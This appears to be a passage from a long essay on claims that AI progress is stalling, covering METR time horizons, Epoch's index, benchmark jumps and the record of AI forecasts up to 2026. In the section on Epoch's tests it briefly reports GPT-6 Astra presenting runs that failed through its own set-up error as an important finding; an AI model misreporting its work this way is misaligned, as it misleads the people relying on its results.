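Since 2018, critics and journalists have announced every few years that AI progress is stalling. Most of them had evidence about only one way of improving AI, usually training larger neural networks on more data, but headline writers presented it as news about AI as a whole. They did the same with the 2025 survey's question about scaling. Testing whether one method is slowing requires a comparison between systems built with that method, while testing whether AI as a whole is slowing requires the scores of the best systems, however developers built them.

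### Two walls, in 2018 and 2022

In January 2018 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked in *Deep Learning* whether the method was approaching a wall. He listed ten limits, including that deep networks needed huge numbers of examples and performed poorly on problems unlike those they were trained on. As evidence of a slowdown, he quoted François Chollet, a Google engineer, who had said that returns in vision and speech were diminishing.

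Chollet was probably right about the standard tests in those two fields, but those tests left little room for improvement. The ImageNet winner of 2015 already made fewer errors than the better of the two people who took the test. There was far more room for improvement in language. BERT, which helped to end the long plateau in document search, appeared nine months after Marcus's paper. It needed far fewer labelled examples for each new task than earlier models, which eased one of the ten problems Marcus had raised.

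Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, wrote on his blog in May 2018 that an AI winter was well on its way. He pointed to problems with self-driving cars, including a fatal crash that spring, and to small gains from much larger networks. No winter followed, and training compute for the largest models kept doubling about every ten months until at least 2022.

Marcus's next warning, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, appeared in Nautilus on 10 March 2022. It opens with Geoffrey Hinton telling a conference in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would read scans better within five years. Six years later no radiologist had lost a job to a machine. That is good evidence against Hinton's forecast, but it doesn't show that programs for reading scans had stopped improving. Marcus mainly argued that larger networks were becoming more fluent without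 becoming trustworthy, and that researchers would have to combine them with symbolic methods.

OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later and the much more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, so the title soon looked wrong. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay had been about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. Progress since 2022 does not refute that narrower claim, partly because developers have done much more than scale. Like Kassan and Winograd, Marcus was forecasting how far a method could eventually go, but someone who read only the title would have thought he was describing the present.

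### The reports of November 2024

The next announcement had better evidence. In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported in quick succession that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. According to The Information, OpenAI's new model, known internally as Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. By 21 November, TIME had published *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024). Marcus felt vindicated, and in a December post quoted in Mind Matters (2024) he noted that the heads of Microsoft and Google had both acknowledged that gains were getting harder.

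In December 2024, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that it was too early to declare scaling over. They noted that until a month earlier most of the industry had expected scaling to continue for the foreseeable future, but that many insiders, including Ilya Sutskever, had since reversed their position. They considered insiders' opinions a poor guide, whether those insiders predicted that scaling would continue or end. In his summary of the essay, the programmer Willison (2024) described the industry's new narrative as a move from larger models to "inference scaling", which means using more computation for each answer. Narayanan and colleagues expected this to help most with problems that have clear right answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, and much less elsewhere.

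The narrow claim was partly right. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which predicted text better than o3 in Kaplan's data but scored lower on capability. Making the model larger had brought a real but modest gain, smaller than the gain from a different kind of training.

The broad claim was wrong when people made it. TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* tracks how models scored on a set of very hard science questions, written so that a web search would not help. In June 2023 the best model barely did better than chance on the hardest of them. OpenAI's o1 passed human experts in September 2024, two months before the reports of a slowdown, and o3 improved on o1 in December. Around the time o3 was announced, the *Wall Street Journal*, WIRED and the *New York Times* ran headlines suggesting that AI was slowing down.

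### How one route slowed and the total did not

In the formula that Ho and colleagues used, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute. Suppose a developer gets a certain gain by raising the budget for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, from $10 million to $100 million. The next gain of the same size requires a budget of $1 billion, and the one after that $10 billion. The formula sets no upper limit on capability, but each step costs so much more than the last that raising the budget becomes unattractive unless chips get cheaper or methods get better.

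By late 2024 developers had two other ways to improve their models. One was to train a pretrained model to reason, using reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The model writes many attempts at a mathematical or programming problem, a program checks the results, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct results more likely. Early efforts used little compute compared with pretraining, so there was plenty of room to expand them.

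The other route was to use more computation on each answer, by having the finished model write a longer chain of reasoning or try several times. If a model solves a problem in 30 percent of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent. A person or a program still has to identify the successful attempt. For code, automatic tests may be enough. Without a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, picking one of the ten at random leaves the success rate at 30 percent.

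Both routes therefore work best where answers are easy to check. This is why the narrow claim of 2024 could be partly true while the best scores kept rising, and why the gains have been so uneven.

### GPT-5 and the length of tasks

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after more than two years of anticipation, and many users were disappointed. That month, the writer Cal Newport asked in the *New Yorker* what would happen if AI did not get much better than this. The evidence for a plateau was mostly impressions and modest gains on some familiar tests, although a measure designed to track the pace of AI progress existed by then.

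METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which the model should succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR pays people to do the tasks and times them, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

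p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and s sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. These figures imply that s is about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete about 26 percent of tasks that take a person eight hours, so a "two-hour horizon" is not a strict cutoff between tasks the model can and cannot complete.

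OpenAI's o3, released in April, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes. GPT-5 followed just under four months later, and the increase in horizon works out to one doubling every six and a half months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, had found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration since 2024. GPT-5 was in line with that trend.

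People who had expected an acceleration had more reason to be disappointed. In a reply to tdo, the user β-redex compared GPT-5 with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. The scenario's accelerating curve predicted an 80 percent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times GPT-5's. Another user, Aaron Staley, noted that scores on a programming benchmark were at 75 percent, while the scenario had predicted 85 percent by the end of the month. Both were right about the scenario's numbers. In December 2025 GPT-5.2 reached 55 minutes at 80 percent, well short of four hours but more than double GPT-5's figure, so progress had fallen far behind the scenario without levelling off.

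| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% success, in hours | Horizon at 80% success, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.5 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6.6 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 40 (a work week) | No figure |

The last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information on METR's update of 20 November 2026. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, which amounts to tenfold growth in a year, compared with 3.3-fold for a doubling time of seven months. METR revised its tasks in January 2026, so comparisons across that date are rough, but no plausible correction would make the table show a plateau. The 80 percent column does rise more slowly than the 50 percent column, and it is the more relevant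 one for someone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

### What is wrong with the time horizon

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that the tasks in the original set all involved software engineering or research. In notes on the revised set, METR (2026) writes that the margins of error are very wide and that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had times from real people, and the rest had estimates. The measurement is therefore least reliable at the task lengths the newest models have now reached.

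ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, worked out how much this matters. METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and treats it as exact, ignoring failed attempts and differences between workers. Taking failures into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between workers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changes by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best workers, which would make the times for those tasks too short compared with the rest and the slope wrong too.

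Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

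This may explain part of the acceleration that METR thought it saw in 2024, since the leading models were passing through roughly that range in 2023 and 2024, but it can't explain the fast growth since then. If anything, Fithian's result makes the later doublings more impressive, because the models have been on the steeper part of the scale.

### Epoch AI's index

The other main instrument, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into one scale, using the approach that Ho and colleagues developed. It does not depend on human working time. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra first with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. By November 2026, two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly level at the top.

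A combined index is harder to saturate than a single test because new benchmarks can replace the ones that models have mastered, but a single number hides differences between skills. Lee also gives separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra, which leads overall, set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering, which many customers pay for, it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. The gaps between leading models are also small enough for statistical error to matter. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change of method meant to give better-justified margins of error.

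The index shares the weaknesses of every benchmark in it. Developers can train for the tests, which mostly contain questions that a program can mark.

### Three tests that started near zero

Individual benchmarks provide more direct evidence against the claims that AI was hitting a wall. Chollet, whose remark about diminishing returns Marcus had quoted in 2018, later designed ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests meant to measure how well a system copes with something new. In ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses small games without instructions. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs, consists of unpublished mathematical problems. The hardest, in Tier 4, are at research level.

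| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (best model, July 2025) | 97.6% on a revised version (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 70.3% with the standard set-up, 100% with an adapted one (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

The first two rises took 14 to 18 months and started around the time of the disappointment over GPT-5. Epoch AI revised the mathematical problems between the two Tier 4 scores, so they are not strictly comparable, but the revision could hardly explain a difference of more than 90 points.

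The ARC-AGI-3 row shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the AI engineering newsletter Latent Space reported a score of 99.9 percent, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same figure. The ARC Prize organisation, which runs the test, later verified 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard set-up, the same model scored 30 points lower, and Claude Fable 5.2 beat it with 79 percent. Even the lower scores are a very large rise in eight months.

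Scores on these tests will soon plateau too, even if AI keeps improving. A model that answers 97.6 percent of Tier 4 correctly can gain at most 2.4 points, so a chart of the record score will be nearly flat from now on.

### Claims of acceleration

By early 2026 some observers were announcing an acceleration, and their evidence needs the same scrutiny as claims of a plateau. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Because Anthropic's share of the total was rising, the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company's growth had sped up.

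The strongest evidence of acceleration so far is an assessment that METR published on 5 November 2026, based on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

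In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the published chart, which plots models on a capability index, in several ways. METR had argued that the whole change was not a single jump caused by Mythos, a new and larger family of models. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well. The distinction matters for the next few years because a jump from a larger model happens once, whereas the effect of a steeper slope would keep adding up.

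If dprkay is right about the jump, the reports of November 2024 look weaker too, because larger models would again have brought a large gain. The slowdown in scaling may have been temporary. However, Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations suggests that better methods produced much of the gain, and there isn't enough public data to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger models.

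### Tasks that no program can mark

The most serious remaining criticism concerns the kinds of tasks on which AI has progressed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added longer tasks and some that require judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of the judgment tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

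Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Staff marked the results against the points they would expect a colleague to get right. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of these points on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models are 65 percent of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier points. The work on every task would have gone back for revision if a person had handed it in.

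The mistakes were substantial. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, even though it had received many examples of Epoch's style.

The next round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), covered six models, and again none met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two have almost the same score on Epoch's index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

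If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's leading model gained 17 points with one new version, while OpenAI's gained nothing on the same tasks in the same few weeks. That would be a plateau for one company and rapid progress for the other. Epoch also dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If a test drops each task once a model has mastered it, scores will stay low even as models improve.

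Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) comes closest to a plateau claim for 2026, though it describes slow growth. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish data on the tasks their own staff give to AI. Naam extended METR's measurements to newer models using Epoch's index and got an 80 percent time horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Comparing the same model on both measures still gave ratios of 33 and 41. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

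The gap is too large to dismiss, but two things probably exaggerate it. The 26.7 hours is Naam's extrapolation, not a METR measurement. Some real requests are also impossible to fulfil, for example because a file is missing, an objection that Naam also discusses. If 15 percent of requests at every length were impossible, GPT-5 would have to succeed on 94 percent of the possible ones to succeed on 80 percent of all requests. On its curve, that would cut its 80 percent horizon from 25 minutes to under 5. Impossible requests could therefore account for a good part of the gap, though a 15 percent share would not account for all of it.

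In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to "continue improving quickly" but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked results and open-ended ones, a distinction that many earlier critics blurred. Kapoor and Narayanan had also worked on the 2024 essay. In the three researchers' own tests, AI agents carried out open-ended research and wrote papers about it, but expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

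AI models do better on tasks whose results can be checked automatically, even when those tasks are hard. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra has helped to solve long-open mathematical problems, yet in Epoch's tests it mistook a flaw in its own experiment for a discovery. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of whether a result is good. Checking a proof step by step provides one, but nobody has a program that decides whether a chart is clear or a research question is worth asking.

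METR, Epoch and Kapoor and colleagues all provide good evidence that the gap exists, but the evidence that it is growing is much weaker. Showing growth would require marking the same open-ended tasks to the same standard at several dates, and most of these tests are only months old. Fable's apparent rise from 65 to 82 percent suggests that open-ended work can also improve quickly. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with each generation of models, which should eventually produce a long record like those for speech recognition and document search.

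## Forecasts drawn from the pace of progress

Several years of flat scores can have at least four causes, and these lead to different forecasts. A forecaster therefore has to work out why the scores are flat before predicting what comes next.

### Why scores go flat

| Cause | Example | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| The test has reached its ceiling | Telephone speech, once faults in the official transcripts made up much of the measured error | Scores will stay flat even if AI keeps improving |
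| The method has reached its limit | Search programs that rank documents by matching words | Scores will stay flat until someone finds a better method, and may then jump |
| Data or computing power is scarce | Neural networks for object recognition before about 2010 | The same method will do better once it has more of either |
| Nobody is running the test | Conversational speech in the years after 2004 | Nothing, because performance may have changed unseen |

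Someone who suspects that scores have hit a ceiling can recheck the test's answer key, as Faria's team did for telephone speech. Training the same method on more data helps show whether the method lacked resources or had reached its limit. Running current systems on an old test fills a gap in the record of results.

Published scores alone rarely settle the matter. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 tests of language models. They call a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, and stagnated if the scores are merely indistinguishable. A new kind of model can end stagnation but can't push scores past a true ceiling. Their index is

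S = exp(−(d/e)²)

where d is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and e is the statistical error of that gap. S is close to 1 when the gap is much smaller than the error. In 29 of the 60 benchmarks it was 0.7 or more.

That count depends heavily on how they calculate the error. Suppose the best model answers 90 percent of 500 questions correctly and the fifth-best answers 88 percent. The usual formula gives an error of about 2 points for the gap, and S is 0.36. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues instead treat the test as if it had only √500, or about 22, questions, which raises the error to 9 points and S to 0.96. When they tried the usual formula, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five categories, although the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed. The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling,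 so forecasters cannot use it to distinguish saturation from stagnation.

A ceiling can also lie well below 100 percent without anyone noticing. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had automatic checks that rejected correct solutions.

### Slow progress or none

In a short series, random variation can hide real progress. The uncertainty of an estimated yearly gain depends on how much single scores vary and how widely the years are spread:

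standard error of the gain = σ / √(sum of (year − average year)²)

Here σ is the typical random variation in one score, assumed to be 1 point. Five yearly scores lie 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 years from the middle. The squares of these distances add up to 10, so the standard error is 1/√10, or 0.32, and the usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 times that, or about ±0.6 points a year. If the true gain is 0.5 points a year, the estimate will differ significantly from zero only about one time in three. With ten yearly scores, the squares add up to 82.5, the margin shrinks to about ±0.2, and the estimate will almost always be significant.

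This example assumes that the forecaster already knows σ. A forecaster who had to estimate σ from the same five scores would need a wider margin, about ±1.0. Half a point a year can also matter a lot, because a system that improves from 90 to 92 percent in four years has eliminated a fifth of its errors.

Charts of record scores can also hide progress, because a record can't fall. Suppose a field gains 0.5 points a year and one lucky system scores 2 points above its true level. The record will then stand for about four years while the rest of the field catches up. Averages can hide progress too. *State-of-the-Art*, a 2025 paper on benchmarking, discusses GLUE, a language benchmark that takes a simple average of scores on nine tasks. A gain of 9 points on one task therefore raises the overall score by only 1 point.

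### S-shaped curves

The gains from a new method often follow an S-shaped curve. They come slowly while people learn to use it, quickly while easy improvements remain, and slowly again as the method nears its limit. A common formula is

gain = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the limit, t is the year, m is the year in which half the gain has arrived, and k sets the steepness. Suppose each method is eventually worth 10 points, k is 1, and the midpoints of successive methods fall in years 5, 15, 25 and so on.

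| Year | Gain from the first method | Gain from the second method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| 12 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 17 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 18.8 |

The long-run average is one point a year, but the total rises by 8.3 points in the five years to year 8, by 1 point in the next four years, and by 8.3 points in the five years after that. Someone who watched only from year 8 to year 12 would correctly see that the first method had levelled off, but would miss the later rise if they expected the whole field to stay level. Speech recognition probably followed a similar pattern between 2004 and 2011.

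Early data are little help in predicting where a curve will level off. A method with a limit of 100 points and a midpoint 2.3 years later would have looked almost the same as the first method for two years. A replacement may also arrive late or never. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish "grind", which takes work and money, from insight, which takes an unexpected idea. People can often estimate how long grind will take. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem. Nobody could sensibly predict when it would be solved, though they thought its age suggested that a proof was not close. In November 2026, 14 years later, mathematicians had a proof, found with the help of AI.

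### How often flat scores jump

The best data on this come from Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. They took results for 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website that collected published scores. About half of the benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates, too few to draw a useful trend. From 654 benchmarks with enough data, they produced 1,079 curves (some benchmarks use several measures) and used a program to sort them by shape.

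| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly steady rise | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then flat | 378 | 35% |
| Flat or nearly flat, then a jump | 241 | 22% |

Of the 619 curves with a long flat stretch, 39 percent later jumped. That share is a rough starting estimate of the chance that a plateau will end, before considering anything specific to the test.

Ott and colleagues' sorting of the progress curves is only rough. They first stretched each curve to run from 0 to 1, so a rise from 95.0 to 95.5 percent could look the same as a rise from 20 to 90. The data stop by mid-2022, and some of the flat curves may have jumped since. They estimate that the website held about a third of record-setting results, and a missing record makes a curve look flatter than it was. That estimate depends on 14 papers they found in a sample of 365, so the true share could be from about a fifth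 to three-fifths.

### Dated predictions of human-level AI

Forecasters have predicted when AI would reach particular achievements since the field began. In a talk in the late 1950s, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that a computer would be "the world's chess champion" within ten years (quoted in a 2016 review of early forecasts by Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation). A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, about thirty years after Simon's deadline.

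Armstrong and Sotala looked for a general pattern in a database of 257 predictions about AI, using the 95 that gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the prediction gave a range. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34 percent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39 percent) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The pattern was much the same among the 15 predictions that had already failed.

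They found no support for a popular theory that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life. Their own explanation was that experts do well at tasks with quick feedback, and nobody gets feedback on a date for human-level AI until the date has passed.

This is good evidence that the experts disagreed too much for most of them to be right, but it is less useful for judging whether experts tend to expect AI too soon. All 15 failures were predictions that AI would arrive by a year that had already passed. Until human-level AI exists, nobody can show that a predicted date was too late, so a count of failures can include only predictions that were too early.

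### The milestone forecasts of 2016 and 2022

Shorter tasks allow a fairer test of forecasts. The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues repeated Hanson's question about progress so far and also asked researchers when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. Alexander scored the median forecasts as of 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. He counted six milestones that had come sooner than forecast and six that had come later or were overdue. His table seems to list eight late ones, but three of those missed by a year or less. The researchers were exactly right about poker (2019) and high school history essays (2023).

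The errors differed by task. AI wrote simple programs, transcribed varied accents and answered open-ended questions about four or five years earlier than forecast. The overdue milestones included beating the best players of StarCraft and Angry Birds, and folding laundry. Games were the most celebrated area of progress in 2016, so perhaps the researchers expected that pace to continue. Research then moved towards language, and few people had much reason to work on Angry Birds.

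The largest error, which became clear only later, was about when AI would prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. The median researcher in 2016 expected this in 2066, but AI did it by 2026.

When Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, the forecasts looked much worse. By 2023 AI had reached nine of the milestones sooner than the new median forecasts, and none later. Eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90 percent range. Some had happened before the survey. A program had beaten leading poker players in 2019, yet the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT reached five others three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

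But the score of nine to nothing exaggerates the problem. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander scored the survey in 2023. The milestones reached long before their median dates are stronger evidence that the forecasts were too slow.

Alexander suggests that respondents were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable more than calculating a date. If so, the forecast date should move one year later with every year that passes. If they were instead working from a settled view of the pace of progress, and progress matched it, the date should not change. Over the six years between the surveys, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the six-year shift expected in the first case and no shift in the second.

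Experienced forecasters also had trouble. On Metaculus, a website where people compete at prediction, the predicted arrival of general AI, by one definition, moved from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. The date then moved gradually later, but fell sharply again in April 2022, when Google published a larger language model that improved on earlier ones about as much as existing trends suggested. Forecasters who had been using those trends would have had little reason to change their predictions.

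### Go before 2016

AlphaGo, a program by Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Scientific American wrote that many people had expected such a win to take at least ten more years. David Fotland, who wrote an older Go program, told the magazine that the leap was "completely unexpected". Hassabis (2026) still writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that the win came a decade before many experts thought possible.

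DeepMind has an obvious interest in that version, since Demis Hassabis runs it, and nobody had carefully surveyed Go experts. But the story has some basis, because Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, guessed in 2014 that beating a professional without a handicap might take ten years.

Simple extrapolation would have done better. Programs had been improving by about one handicap stone a year, and in 2010 Zen needed six stones to beat a professional. At that rate, a program would have needed no handicap against the same player by about 2016. Lee was much stronger, so a careful forecaster might have added two or three years. AlphaGo was still ahead of the trend, but by much less than a decade.

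### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 subject experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers. The questions covered AI, energy, and biological and nuclear weapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38.

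Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Experts gave it an 8.6 percent chance. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

A single surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3 percent chance do sometimes happen. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6 percent. These figures are second-hand and leave out the outcomes that did not occur, so someone who gave every possible advance a 100 percent chance would get a perfect score. Together with the milestone surveys, though, they make a fairly good case that forecasts made in 2022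 underestimated the pace of AI progress.

### Which way the errors ran

| Forecasts | Errors found so far | Errors that scoring would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simon's chess forecast | AI took about thirty years longer | None |
| 95 predictions of human-level AI, scored in 2012 | 15 failed because AI had not arrived | Any prediction that was too late |
| 2016 milestones, scored in 2023 | Six came sooner, six later or overdue | Late arrivals among milestones forecast for after 2023 |
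| Expert guesses about Go | AI was up to a decade faster | Guesses that nobody recorded |
| 2022 milestones, scored in 2023 | Nine came sooner | All late arrivals |
| AI questions in the 2022 tournament | AI was faster than most expected | Questions still open |

Early optimists expected general intelligence far too soon, but from about 2014 most forecasters underestimated AI on tasks involving language, mathematics and Go. Sceptics who predicted permanent limits were also wrong, including Fortner on speech and Minsky on logical reasoning by neural networks.

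Recent optimists have also been wrong, but in the other direction and by less. One example is the *AI 2027* scenario's forecast for the end of 2025. Another appears in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps enough for models to complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August. GPT-5 reached that success rate on tasks of about two and a quarter hours. He concluded that the large jump had not come, although progress was about 50 percent faster than its historical rate, with METR's time horizon doubling every 135 days instead of every 210.

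Moving every forecast date earlier would not correct for past bias, because the bias changed direction between the early decades and the 2020s and still differs between tasks such as mathematics and laundry.

### What the forecasts of 2026 predict

Two groups published prominent forecasts in 2026 with headline dates more than twenty years apart, but they were predicting different things. Such forecasts depend heavily on wording. In the 2016 survey, the median answer was 2061 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2138 for automating every occupation.

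The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, uses two milestones, the Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Its November update, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), mostly concerns the first. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| | Superhuman AI Researcher | TED-AI | The panel's AGI |
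|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | AI research | Virtually all tasks | Every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | A company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers without AI | Better than top experts | Better than the 90th percentile professional on at least 90% of useful tasks |
| Must be on sale | No | No | Yes |
| Price limit | None | None | Five times the cost of human labour |
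| Who has to agree | Nobody | Nobody | More than half of the panel |

TED-AI requires greater ability than the panel's AGI, but it could still come first. The panel's definition of AGI excludes a TED-AI that a company uses only internally, as well as any system sold at ten times the price of human labour.

Lifland and colleagues all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. The median expert on the panel gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, the median expert's median year was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

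The panel's forecast therefore implies only a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (80 percent times one half), rather than an even chance. By the same calculation, the expert median of 2039 for a 25 percent chance becomes a 20 percent chance by that year. Combining medians like this is only approximate, but the adjustment widens the disagreement. Sales, prices and the need for agreement might explain a delay of several years, but hardly one of two decades.

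### How the two groups use pace

The AI Futures Project works from the measured speed of AI research. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for its November estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues turned this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. (Two to the power 0.8 is 1.74, and the same calculation for METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.4.)

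This surprised them. In August even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They handled the surprise in two ways:

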